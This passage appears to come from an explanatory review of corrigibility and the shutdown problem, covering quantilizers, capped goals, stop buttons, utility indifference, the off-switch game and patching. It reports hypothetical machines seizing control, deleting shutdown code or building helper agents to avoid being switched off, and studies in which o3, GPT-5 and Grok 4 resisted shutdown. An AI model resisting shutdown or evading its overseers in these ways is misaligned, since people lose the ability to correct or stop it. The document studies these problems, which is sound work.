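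But a production goal that repeats every year with no end date gives the machine a stake in every future year. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that people will close the factory for good. Suppose too that the machine could make one attempt to seize control, with a 90% chance of success. If it succeeded, nobody could close the factory afterward, and if it failed, the factory would close at once. Without an attempt, the chance that the factory is still running is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, after ten years, but it falls below 0.90 after eleven years and to about 0.37 after a century. With an attempt, the chance stays at 0.90. A machine that counted every year equally would therefore make the attempt, even though its yearly output is capped.

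A single, short deadline is therefore the strongest of these limits. *Superintelligence 12* also notes that short time horizons make investing in infrastructure less valuable than working directly on the task. If the machine cannot do much before the deadline, Premise 3 is much weaker. But many jobs people would want from a very capable machine, such as curing a disease, take much longer than ten minutes.

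### Picking at random from ordinary plans

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, worked out a precise version of "good enough, and nothing strange". MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced the design, which Taylor called a *quantilizer*. It chooses a plan in four steps:

1. Start from a base distribution, which gives the probability that an ordinary person in this position would choose each possible plan.
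2. Rank the plans by expected utility.
3. Keep only the best fraction *q* of the distribution, for example the top 10%.
4. Pick one of the remaining plans at random, in proportion to how likely the ordinary person was to choose it.

With *q* = 1, the quantilizer imitates people. As *q* shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximiser that chooses only among things people might do. At values in between, it makes paperclips the way a good factory manager would on a good day, perhaps by adding a night shift or fixing the slowest machine on the line. Factory managers almost never try to turn the planet into computers, so the quantilizer is very unlikely to try it either, even if that plan has the highest expected utility.

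"Very unlikely" has an exact meaning here. Keeping only the top fraction *q* multiplies the probability of each surviving plan by at most 1/*q*. If D(a) is the probability that an ordinary person picks plan *a*, and Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer does, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now let h(a) be the harm that plan *a* does, which is never less than zero. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all the plans gives

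expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (expected harm from ordinary behaviour) / q

If ordinary managers cause £1,000 of damage a year on average, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% causes at most £10,000 on average, and one that picks from the top 1% causes at most £100,000. Nobody has to list the kinds of damage beforehand. Taylor also proved that no other method with the same guarantee gets more expected utility.

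The same bound applies to catastrophes. Suppose people choose a catastrophic plan one time in a billion. A maximiser will always choose such a plan if that plan scores highest.

| Fraction q | Highest possible chance of picking a catastrophic plan |
|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| 0.000001 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.000000001 | No protection |

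The last rows show how the need for safety limits what a quantilizer can do. It can do a job at little risk if the job needs only the kind of plan that one manager in a hundred would think of. But if the job needs an idea that only one person in a billion would have, *q* has to be so small that the guarantee is too weak to be useful.

MIRI argues that the design also escapes Armstrong's objection. Building a maximiser may be a good way to pass a threshold, but a quantilizer avoids doing so as long as that action is very unlikely under the base distribution. How unlikely it is depends on whom the machine imitates, since AI engineers build powerful optimisers far more often than factory managers do. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, note that a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers too. They also ask where a distribution that people can trust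 would come from. The need for such a distribution is the design's main weak point, because the guarantee only limits danger relative to the base distribution. If ordinary behaviour is already dangerous, a limit of ten times that danger does not make the machine safe.

Taylor found that quantilizers behave poorly when they make choices repeatedly, and the 1/*q* bound helps to explain why. A machine that quantilizes ten decisions with *q* = 0.1 can make a particular chain of ten steps up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as an ordinary person would, so the bound gives no protection against a harmful chain that an ordinary person would follow one time in a billion. Designers can avoid this by ranking whole courses of action, but they then need a base distribution over those, which is harder to obtain.

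The guarantee has another condition, which Carey (2019) examined in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* Carey divides a plan's real value into the part that the designers wrote down and a hidden part that they left out. The designers know only that the hidden part is not too bad on average when people act. If hidden effects can be harmful but never beneficial, quantilizing gives the best guarantee available. If they can be either, without limit, only pure imitation has any guarantee. Suppose that half of the ordinary plans do 100 units of hidden harm and the other half do 100 units of hidden good, so that people appear to do no harm on average. If the harmful half scores higher on the written goal, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 always picks from that half and does 100 units of hidden harm. Carey's essay *When to use quantilization* concludes that the realistic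 assumption for a fully general, autonomous task is that hidden effects can go either way.

Carey also tried the method on three simulated tasks whose rewards left out part of what the designer wanted. In one, a car had to get out of a valley but was rewarded for moving to the right. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards but was rewarded for leaning forwards. The third was a pinball game in which a player can score endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Programs that maximised the reward exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers achieved more of what the designer wanted. The quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of the human players only in the hopping task, with *q* = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The theory offered a guarantee only for pinball, one of the tasks where imitation did better. The experiments support quantilizing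 over maximising but give much less reason to prefer it to copying people.

### Two experiments with limited goals

In *BioBlue* (2025, revised February 2026), Pihlakas and Kuriakose also tested language models on simple tasks whose goals had a built-in limit, so more was not always better. In one task, the model had to keep a quantity close to a target while random changes pushed it up and down. At each step it typed how many units to add and then saw its reward, which included a penalty of ten points for every unit of deviation once the quantity was more than ten units off. Another task had two such quantities, each with its own target. They tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini in ten 100-step trials per task.

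Both models mostly succeeded with a single target. With two targets, they often did well for a while and then let one quantity grow far past its target. In one trial, GPT-4o mini held both quantities near their targets for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second and finished with it 227 units too high. In another, it added increasing amounts, up to 325 units in a step, and finished nearly 11,000 units too high. *BioBlue* gives examples of these failures but no overall failure rates.

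Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare this behaviour to a runaway optimiser, which it resembles on a graph. But Bostrom's machine overshoots because that raises its expected utility, while here overshooting drastically lowered the score. In the step where GPT-4o mini added 325 units, it gained 325 points and lost about 110,000 for missing the target. A competent maximiser would have stopped adding. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest, among other explanations, that the models had begun to copy their own recent answers. They did not test this, but it fits a model that repeats or escalates a pattern while its score collapses. Both models were small and are now old, and nobody appears to have published a repeat on newer ones. The experiment is a warning about giving long tasks to weak models, but it is little evidence of whether a capable machine would respect a cap.

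The limit was on the reward itself in Metoyer (2026), *Satisfied, Not Solving*, a study from November. Metoyer trained small reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error from rewards, to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a grid of squares. Besides the reward for finishing, each agent had three "needs" that built up over time, and it earned a further reward whenever it relieved them. If D is the total level of need, the reward at each step is the amount by which D falls. Over an episode of *T* steps these rewards add up to

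(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D₍T−1₎ − D₍T₎) = D₀ − D₍T₎

All the middle terms cancel. Since D started at 0.75 and cannot fall below zero, no agent could earn more than 0.75 in this way. Metoyer then gave some agents an extra action that reset all their needs to zero. This let them tamper with their own reward, but the cap still applied.

Only 2 of 80 training runs with the reset learnt to solve the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second grid task, none of the 20 runs with the reset learnt to solve it, while all 20 without it did. Yet the agents could have earned more reward by not giving up. On a sample of 200 layouts, an agent that pressed the reset once or twice and then went to the goal could collect at least 1.46 in total, while the agents that Metoyer trained with the reset collected about 0.7.

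These agents failed in nearly the opposite way to Bostrom's machine, which never stops because it can always do slightly better. They got less than half of what they could have had, and their behaviour stayed close to random. Metoyer suggests that random button-pressing already hit the reset often enough to collect most of the capped reward, and that this steady reward obscured the rare one for reaching the goal, but did not test the explanation. The study covers two small tasks and one learning algorithm, and it is too recent to expect replications. It does show that a learner may not adopt the behaviour its reward provably favours.

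Penalizing resets helped here as well. In one setting, the agents solved the task in 1 of 20 runs when pressing reset carried no penalty. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, they solved it in 3 of 20 runs, and with a penalty of 0.1 they solved it in all 20. Metoyer had predicted only 3 at the higher penalty.

### When the goal was never the one specified

Designers can write a cap, a threshold, a deadline or a penalty for effort into a goal, but these limit the machine only if it has that goal. Suppose that developers train a factory controller by rewarding it for each clip up to a million, and for nothing beyond that. In training, it stops at a million every time. It may have learnt the goal of making a million clips, but it could equally have learnt the goal of completing as many production runs as possible, since both lead to the same behaviour in training. With the second goal, it would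 end each run at exactly a million clips, but nothing would limit the number of runs.

Yudkowsky says he meant the story to illustrate this kind of failure, and a better number does not fix it, because the number was only part of the request. A quantilizer is less vulnerable in one respect, because its guarantee holds even when the written goal is bad. But its designers must be able to build a machine that really chooses the way a quantilizer does, and a system that learns its own way of choosing during training may not.

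The owner could also deliver only enough wire for a million clips. That limit does not depend on the machine's goal, and it holds as long as the machine cannot get wire elsewhere.

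## Would a stop button or a stop condition be enough?

Many readers of the parables would rather give the owner a stop button than limit the machine in advance, because the owner can then see what it does before deciding. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, discussed this fix in a talk at Google about Mickey Mouse and the broom. MIRI's 2017 transcript, *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, gives the broom the utility function from the earlier cauldron example, which scores only whether the cauldron is full. Mickey's own utility function would be much longer, and Soares starts it with −10 for a flooded workshop, +0.2 if the result is funny and −1,000,000 if someone gets killed.

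When the water rises, Mickey tries to stop the broom. But a broom that stops too early leaves the cauldron empty and scores 0, so it has the same reason as the coffee robot to prevent this. Mickey might therefore write the button into the broom's goal:

- 1 if the cauldron is full and the button is off
- 1 if the broom is suspended and the button is on
- 0 otherwise

Soares points out that the broom could meet the definition of "suspended" while a helper it had built went on carrying water. Even if the definition has no loopholes, the broom can still have a reason to influence whether the button is pressed. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 for filling the cauldron if nobody presses the button, or for suspending itself if somebody does. If it expects a 0.9 chance of filling the cauldron and is certain it can suspend itself, it has a reason to get the button pressed. If Mickey cuts the reward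 for suspension to 0.5, the broom has a reason to keep him away from the button. A reward of exactly 0.9 would balance the two, but if the cauldron then sprang a leak and the chance of filling it fell to 0.7, the broom would again have a reason to get the button pressed.

A stop condition doesn't need anyone to press a button. Mickey could add a line to the program that halts the broom when the water reaches the brim. This works for a washing machine, which stops at the end of its cycle because it doesn't search for plans. The broom does, and it ranks them by the chance that the cauldron ends up full. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, explains why the added line can fail if such a machine can edit its own code. The rest of the program still ranks plans as before, so if the gauge might be wrong, a plan that deletes the line ranks above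 one that keeps it.

Arbital's *Patch resistance* describes a longer series of repairs. Programmers write a shutdown function into an AI's code, and the AI deletes it once it can modify itself. They take a million points off its score for deleting or blocking the function, so it allows the shutdown but arranges to start up again afterward. They then penalize it for running after a shutdown, and it builds a separate agent to continue its work while it is technically off. Each penalty rules out one plan but leaves the AI's reason for resisting shutdown in place, so the next-best plan is usually similar. This story is also invented, and the last penalty would have worked on an AI that couldn't build another agent, which shows how much each patch depends on what the AI is unable to do.

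In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) compare such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. They would rather build a machine that never has the incentive. They think it is a mistake to write a program that would search for ways to harm its programmers, even if the programmers are sure the search will fail.

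### Making the machine indifferent

*Corrigibility* gave the field its word for a machine that cooperates with correction. A corrigible machine tolerates or helps attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not deceive or manipulate its programmers, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds other systems. Soares and colleagues then studied the stop button as a small test case. They wanted a utility function that meets five requirements:

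1. The machine shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get somebody else to press it.
4. It builds helpers and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

Mickey's second attempt breaks the third requirement, and his third attempt breaks the second. If a machine's goal is to be shut down and it cannot reach the button, it might do something terrible so that people will press it.

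*Utility indifference* is an attempt to balance the two cases and keep them balanced. Stuart Armstrong, whose argument about satisficers appeared earlier, proposed the idea, and *Corrigibility* works out a version for a machine that acts once, sees whether anyone has pressed the button, and then acts again. Let U_N be its normal utility function and U_S one that rewards shutting down. If its first action is *a*, its combined utility is

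U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does

where the correction term is

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

The correction adds the value the machine would have expected without a press, which removes its reason to prevent one, and subtracts the value it expects from shutting down, which removes its reason to cause one. If filling the cauldron has an expected value of 0.9 and suspension is worth 1, the correction is −0.1 and a press is worth 0.9. If a leak lowers the expected value of filling the cauldron to 0.7, the correction becomes −0.3 and a press is worth 0.7, so Mickey no longer has to guess the right reward.

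Soares and colleagues prove that this machine shuts down after a press, because the correction depends only on its first action and so cannot affect its choice of the second. They also prove that it will not give up any normal utility just to change the chance of a press. This is a premise-level fix for the simplest form of the problem. But until somebody presses the button, the machine behaves exactly as if nobody ever will, so it fails in two ways.

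One failure concerns the fourth requirement. Suppose the machine is writing software for cranes on a building site. Software that responds to the button gives a normal expected utility of 0.900, and simpler software that ignores it gives 0.901. If somebody presses the button, cranes running the first program stop safely, and U_S is 1. Cranes running the simpler program keep swinging, and U_S is −1000.

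| Software | Value if nobody presses | U_S after a press | Correction | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the button | 0.900 | 1 | −0.100 | 0.900 |
| Ignores the button | 0.901 | −1000 | 1000.901 | 0.901 |

The correction cancels the whole penalty for the disaster, so the machine gains 0.001 by picking the software that ignores the button, and it does so. Soares said in the talk that the machine would, for the same reason, approve an update that deleted every reference to the button as dead code.

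In the other failure, the machine's normal goal gives it a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss has an expected utility of 5. If the machine builds a mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, and the expected utility without a press is 10. The correction gives the machine the same utility after a press, so it builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't make heads more likely. *Corrigibility* calls this "managing the news", and it breaks the third requirement. A machine that couldn't reach the button might instead commit itself to doing damage after every bad outcome, so that people would press the button.

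Later proposals had similar problems. In one that Arbital describes, the machine always calculates as if the button had a 25% chance of being pressed, whatever the real probability. It could buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and then calculate as if it had a 75% chance of winning. Soares and colleagues thought the machine might avoid such mistakes if it considered what its action would cause, instead of treating the action as evidence. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed a design based on this idea, but Arbital reports a suspicion that their machine would assign almost no probability to the actual world.

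The results are better for some simple learning programs. Armstrong and Laurent Orseau asked whether a program that people sometimes interrupt will learn to avoid interruptions. As Arbital explains, a standard method called Q-learning rates each situation by the best move available from it. An interruption doesn't change which move is best, so the program doesn't learn to avoid being interrupted. Another method, SARSA, learns from what actually happened, so it may learn to avoid situations that lead to interruptions. A small change to SARSA prevents this. Both results assume a program that cannot rewrite itself, so they don't cover the crane software.

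Designers of a stop button must also define "off". Soares and colleagues ask what a machine should do if it gets the signal while constructing a building. If it drops control of its heavy machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby, but if it first takes down what it has built, part of it must keep running for hours or days. They concluded in 2015 that no known solution met all five requirements.

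### Making the machine unsure

An indifferent machine has no preference about whether somebody switches it off. Russell's proposal, a robot that serves human values but is unsure what they are, would give the machine a reason to preserve people's ability to do so. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues formalized this idea in the off-switch game. In the game, a robot considering an action can go ahead without asking, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the person, but only the person knows whether the action is good.

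Suppose the robot gives a 0.6 probability that the action is worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −20. Going ahead has an expected value of

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

Switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits, and the person always judges correctly, the good action goes ahead and the bad one does not:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is worth 6 more than the next-best option. The robot keeps its off switch working because a press would give it information about whether its plan is good. A switch that lightning might trip would not provide that information, because lightning is as likely to interrupt a good plan as a bad one.

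Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot facing a person who always chooses correctly never does better by disabling its off switch, and does worse if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot has less reason to wait for the person's decision as it becomes more confident about whether the action is good, and it may have no reason to wait if the person makes mistakes. The last column of the table adds a person who judges wrongly one time in ten.

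| Probability that the action is good | Go ahead | Wait for a person who is always right | Wait for a person who is wrong one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 7.9 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.89 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

With this fallible person, the robot waits when it is 90% sure but not when it is 99% sure. People would sometimes want it not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not offer its passenger an off switch. But the same calculation would lead an overconfident robot to ignore an adult who was right. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the model to any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

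The robot needs to be as uncertain as the evidence warrants. Designers can't solve this by making it unsure about everything, because it would then have no idea which action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this problem gets worse when the robot has more actions to choose from.

### Does the deference last?

The best-known objection to this design, from Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, is that a robot that defers to people because they know something it doesn't will stop deferring once it has learnt what they know. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection with an AI that thinks people are equally likely to want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer tries to switch it off.

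The AI drops the first theory and assigns equal probability to the other two. Suppose it would achieve 100 by following the correct theory and 0 by following the wrong one, while people left to themselves would achieve 60 by its measure. Picking either theory has an expected value of 50, and so does making half of each product. Shutting down has an expected value of 60, so given these options, the AI lets the programmer switch it off.

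The AI could also avoid the shutdown, watch people until it knew which theory was right, and then follow that theory for a value close to 100. Expecting to learn the answer later is enough to make shutdown look like a loss now.

If one of the three theories is true, this may not matter much, since people would end up with what they want. But if they want none of the three, the AI won't learn this however long it watches them, because it never considered any other theory. It will make red paperclips or yellow staples while people try to stop it. *Corrigibility* has an earlier example, a machine that aims to maximize everyone's inner satisfaction but isn't sure how. Its programmers expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The machine would use their complaints to work out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and would still resist being switched off.

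Russell replied to Astral Codex Ten that the example assumes an AI that is completely certain of something false. A sensible design would begin with a very wide range of theories and never rule out the true one. While unsure, it would act cautiously and ask permission. People might object to the AI staying on to watch them, so it should ask about that too, unless it knew that doing so was harmless. If its final theory were only slightly wrong, people would still get nearly everything they wanted, probably far more than they could achieve alone.

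Yudkowsky answered that the AI doesn't have to be certain. It stops asking when it expects to lose more than it gains by gathering further evidence, and then acts on the average of its remaining theories. He expects that average to be far from human values for any learning rule that people now know how to write. A perfect rule would produce an AI that did what people wanted but still would not let them switch it off or change the rule.

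Both sides accept that the outcome depends on whether the AI could be wrong in a way that no evidence would correct. Russell has a good answer to the claim that uncertainty is useless, because an uncertain machine has a reason to accept correction while people know things it cannot easily find out. But a stop button is meant to protect people from mistakes the designers missed, and one of those mistakes could be in the rule the machine uses to learn from people. The off-switch game cannot settle this, because the robot's only source of information in the game is the person's decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself.

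Designers would also have to build a machine that was unsure in this way. Yudkowsky says nobody knows how to give this kind of goal to a modern AI, which learns by trial and error. Russell agrees that this is a problem for systems based purely on deep learning, but thinks future systems might combine deep learning with parts that people can program directly.

### No preference about how long to run

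In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley asks how general the problem is. Thornley looks for a machine that shuts down when somebody presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The first of three theorems concerns a machine that can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely. If the machine prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one, it will reliably choose to make a press less likely, and if it has the opposite preference, it will choose to make one more likely.

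The theorem needs six conditions:

- Adding other options to the menu does not change a preference between two options.
- A machine that prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C.
- A higher chance of the better result is better.
- Moving probability between equally good results makes no difference.
- The machine plans by predicting its own later choices.
- It does not care about tampering with the button in itself, only about the results.

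The conditions do not require a full utility function, so Thornley's result applies to more machines than the broom. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley also wrote that the more patient a machine is, the more it will give up to control the button.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions the sixth condition. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk than leave it, but drops it when told to. A machine might likewise prefer to keep running but prefer to stop if someone asks, either because the request is evidence that something is going wrong or because the machine cares about doing what people ask. A machine that cares about requests doesn't meet the sixth condition, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

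That is a fair limit on the theorem, but it makes Premise 2 harder to defend, since designers would have to build a machine that cares about requests in the right way. Thornley doubts that they could reliably train it to dislike tampering. Thorstad replies that a machine can fall well short of doing everything people want and still stop when they urgently warn it of a catastrophe. Neither argument shows what training will produce.

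Thornley's own solution relies on the fact that none of the conditions requires the machine to have a preference between every pair of outcomes. The machine could prefer more coins to fewer in runs of the same length, but have no preference between a short run and a long one. Thornley calls this *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST.

Someone can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. A person who is indifferent between two £10 notes will take whichever one comes with an extra penny, but a person who can't decide between a job in Rome and a job in Oslo won't usually be swayed by an extra penny a year in Oslo. If a machine were indifferent between five coins in a short run and five in a long run, it would prefer six in the long run to five in the short one, which would give it a reason to prevent an early shutdown. Extra coins don't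 create that reason if the machine has no preference between runs of different lengths.

Thornley argued in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) that, with some further conditions, such a machine will ignore how its actions change the chances of different run lengths. Suppose that guarding the button costs one coin however long the machine runs. The machine compares its options separately for each run length, finds that guarding the button always leaves it a coin worse off, and leaves the button alone. But if keeping the button working also costs a coin, the same reasoning leads the machine to let it break. So POST alone doesn't ensure that the machine will make the repairs *Corrigibility* asks for, or that its helpers will obey the button.

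Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to behave this way in 2026, in experiments that Thorstad describes. The agents moved around small grids collecting coins and could press a button to make the run longer. The training reward pays less for a run length the more often the agent has recently chosen it, so the agent does best by varying its choice. Cullen and colleagues scored each agent's *neutrality* from the probability Pr(l) that it chose each length *l*:

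Neutrality = −Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l)

With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, the maximum. One that chooses the longer run 90% of the time scores about 0.47. A second measure, *usefulness*, is the share of available coins that an agent collects given the length of its run. The trained agents came close to the best possible score on both measures.

Thorstad objects that an agent can be perfectly useful and still collect far less than it could. Suppose a short run offers one coin and a long run offers 100. An agent that chooses between them at random with equal odds, then collects everything available, gets a perfect usefulness score but averages only 50.5 coins. An ordinary agent would extend every run and collect 100. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that they are better off not paying their taxes whether or not they go to jail,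 and forgets that not paying affects whether they go to jail.

The same disregard for how long it runs stops the agent from guarding its off switch. It is a drawback when the agent can easily choose how long to run, because people often want a machine to stay on and finish a job. The drawback should be smaller where running longer uses up something the agent values however long it runs, since a machine that reasons as Thornley describes would not give that up to keep running. The experiments support training for neutrality in small grids, but they don't show that it would work in a machine that could make long-term plans and build helpers.

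### Telling a language model to accept shutdown

Nobody writes a utility function for a language model, so researchers have to test how it treats shutdown. Thorstad reviews a 2026 study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which he considers the most comprehensive. They gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that continuing would lead to a shutdown. When the models were not told to allow the shutdown, the three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted it in most trials.

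GPT-5 stopped resisting shutdown completely when it was instructed to allow it, and o3 stopped almost completely. Grok 4 still resisted in most trials, even when the instruction made clear that it should allow shutdown before finishing the task. Its resistance became rare only when the instruction put shutdown above everything else. All three models are from 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones.

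One reading is that these models have something like a drive to keep running, which instructions can suppress but don't always remove. A simpler explanation is that the models' priorities were unclear. The researchers had told them to finish a task, then described a shutdown that would prevent this, without saying which mattered more.

A 2025 follow-up by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind favours the second reading. They tested three leading models and found that the resistance disappeared when the instructions also explained how to comply. It also disappeared when the models were told that the shutdown would wipe them and make way for a more capable system. A model with a strong drive to survive should have resisted more in that case. The resistance that remained in Grok 4 is harder to explain as confusion, but it could still come from giving too much weight to finishing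 the task.

The coffee robot has no drive to survive either, only a task to finish, so "unclear priorities" is close to Russell's own diagnosis. But adding one sentence changed how most of the models behaved, whereas a robot with a fixed goal would have taken that sentence as a warning that somebody might switch it off. This is good evidence against treating today's language models as simple maximisers of the task they are given. Thorstad adds that none of the models faced a situation where continuing would have caused serious harm, and that all these results come from one kind of task. *ShutdownMod* (October 2026) proposes a way to turn any record of an AI agent's work into a shutdown test, which could provide a much wider range of tasks.

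### Making it a rule

Companies have started to write acceptance of shutdown into their policies. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) lists "loss of control" among the dangers for which the company assesses its most advanced models, and the term covers a model that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down. In September, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models. The draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

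A rule like this describes the behaviour developers want, so it helps with outer alignment. A model will follow it only if training or the system's design makes it do so. If developers reward a model for stopping in thousands of practice cases, it might learn to stop whenever the right person asks. But if little was at stake in most of those cases, it might instead learn to stop only when little is at stake. To find out which it learned, testers would need cases in which stopping ruins a long, nearly finished job and the model has some way to avoid being stopped.

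The rule also has to cover whatever the model has started. If a model has handed parts of a job to twenty other agents, stopping the model may leave all twenty running, and some may be halfway through a step that is dangerous to abandon. Developers would have to decide which agents must stop and in what order, and test whether each agent passes the stop request on to any others it has started.

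## Can the bad outcomes be ruled out one at a time?

A stop button works only if somebody notices the trouble in time. Many readers would rather list in advance what the machine must not do, and add to the list whenever it goes wrong in a new way. Programmers call each addition a patch. Yudkowsky's story of the Outcome Pump, a machine that resets time until a chosen outcome occurs, is mostly about this kind of patching.

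### The mother in the burning building

The owner in Yudkowsky's 2007 story can't ask the pump to save his mother because it doesn't understand English, but it has 3D scanners and some pattern-matching software. He holds up a photo of her head and shoulders, uses the software to pick out the body attached to them, and makes a reset less likely the further that body gets from the centre of the building.

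The pump never breaks the laws of physics. It only changes the odds of things that could have happened anyway. If it resets time after 99% of heads and 1% of tails, a fair coin comes up tails 99 times out of 100. In general, each future gets a weight of

weight = P(future) × (1 − P(reset | future))

A gas explosion is improbable and would kill the mother, but it would throw her far from the centre, so it is very unlikely to trigger a reset.

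The pump has an Emergency Regret Button, which makes a reset almost certain when pressed. The button should rule out futures the owner would regret, but only if he lives to press it. In the story, a burning beam crushes him as he reaches for it. Suppose one explosion in 10,000 kills him before he can press the button, he presses it after all the others, and pressing it fails to cause a reset one time in a billion. Then, among the explosions that aren't reset, he dies before pressing the button in about 100,000 for every one in which he presses it.

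Yudkowsky next has the owner rule out explosions by making a reset almost certain if the building's materials end up spread over too large a volume. His mother instead falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky then imagines a longer, contract-style wish in which every clause blocks an outcome that somebody has already thought of. It defines "mother" by birth and shared genes, and it forbids exploding the building, crumbling its walls so that it no longer has an inside, and waiting for a rescue worker to carry out her body after the fire.

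The wish keeps growing because the owner cares about much more than where his mother is. He wants her unburnt and not traumatised, and he wants her to go on seeing her friends. He would accept the family dog's death to save her, but would rather avoid it. Yudkowsky grants that all these judgments together have a finite *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that would reproduce them. That length could still be large, though, and nobody can tell beforehand which judgments will matter in a given rescue. He concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", a claim the 2024 note defends against misreading.

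The conclusion applies to powerful machines. Yudkowsky puts genies that aren't very powerful or intelligent in a separate class, and a motorised stretcher that can only roll down a ramp would need a very short list of prohibitions. A machine that can bring about more kinds of future needs a longer list.

### Just outside the ban

The same thing happens without a time machine whenever a system searches for the highest-scoring plan. Suppose an AI scores plans by how happy it expects them to make people, and its programmers ban each bad plan as they discover it.

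| Plan | Score | Ban that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Inject people with heroin | 100 | No heroin injections |
| Inject people with cocaine | 98 | No injecting any drug on the official list |
| Invent a new drug and inject people with it | 95 | No injecting people with any drug |
| Pay others to do the injecting | 93 | No drugging people without their consent |
| Run adverts that persuade people to take heroin | 90 | No promoting drugs |
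| Alter people's brains to make their own opiates | 88 | Nobody has thought of one |
| Tell jokes and help with the chores | 40 | None needed |

Five bans lower the AI's score by 12 points and bring it no closer to telling jokes. After each ban, the AI moves to the plan most like the forbidden one that the ban doesn't cover, which alignment writers call the *nearest unblocked strategy*. The first plan scored well because it produced intense chemical pleasure, and other plans that do the same score nearly as well. The bans describe plans by other features, such as the name of the drug or who holds the syringe. The list of bans is complete only when it covers every harmful plan that scores above the best harmless one.

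The programmers may believe they have finished long before that. If the AI hasn't thought of altering brains, it will go back to jokes and chores after the fifth ban, and the patches will seem to have worked. But a more capable version would think of altering brains. Good behaviour after a patch is therefore weak evidence that a more capable system will behave well under the same patch.

This problem arises only when the system searches for high scores among more plans than anyone can check. In noughts and crosses, a programmer who bans the centre square can look at the other eight and see that none is a close substitute. The problem also arises only when the programmers can't write down exactly what they want. Chess has far too many positions to list, but a program can test for checkmate perfectly, so nobody has to keep patching the definition of winning.

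One could object that no competent team would tell an AI to maximise happiness with a list of exceptions, and that the table only shows how bad that design is. That seems right about the table's limits. It is an argument against relying on exceptions to rescue a bad goal, and we can't conclude much from it about a system that has a better goal or doesn't maximise anything.

### Why some problems resist patches

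Arbital calls a problem patch-resistant if most simple fixes would make it reappear somewhere else. It attributes this to instrumental convergence, as in the series of shutdown patches that ended with the AI building a helper, and to the complexity of what people want. To illustrate the second cause, Arbital describes an AI that tries to do good by making people smile. The AI proposes pinning their lips in place with metal. The programmers redirect it to the brain states behind smiles, and it proposes heroin. They exclude artificial drugs, and it proposes genetic changes that make the body produce its own. When they explain that happiness should come from real events, it proposes putting everyone in a simulated world.

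These two sources need different remedies. A designer can end the shutdown series by removing the machine's reason to resist, without settling what people value. The smiling series has no such simple fix, because each new target is still far less complicated than what the programmers mean by happiness.

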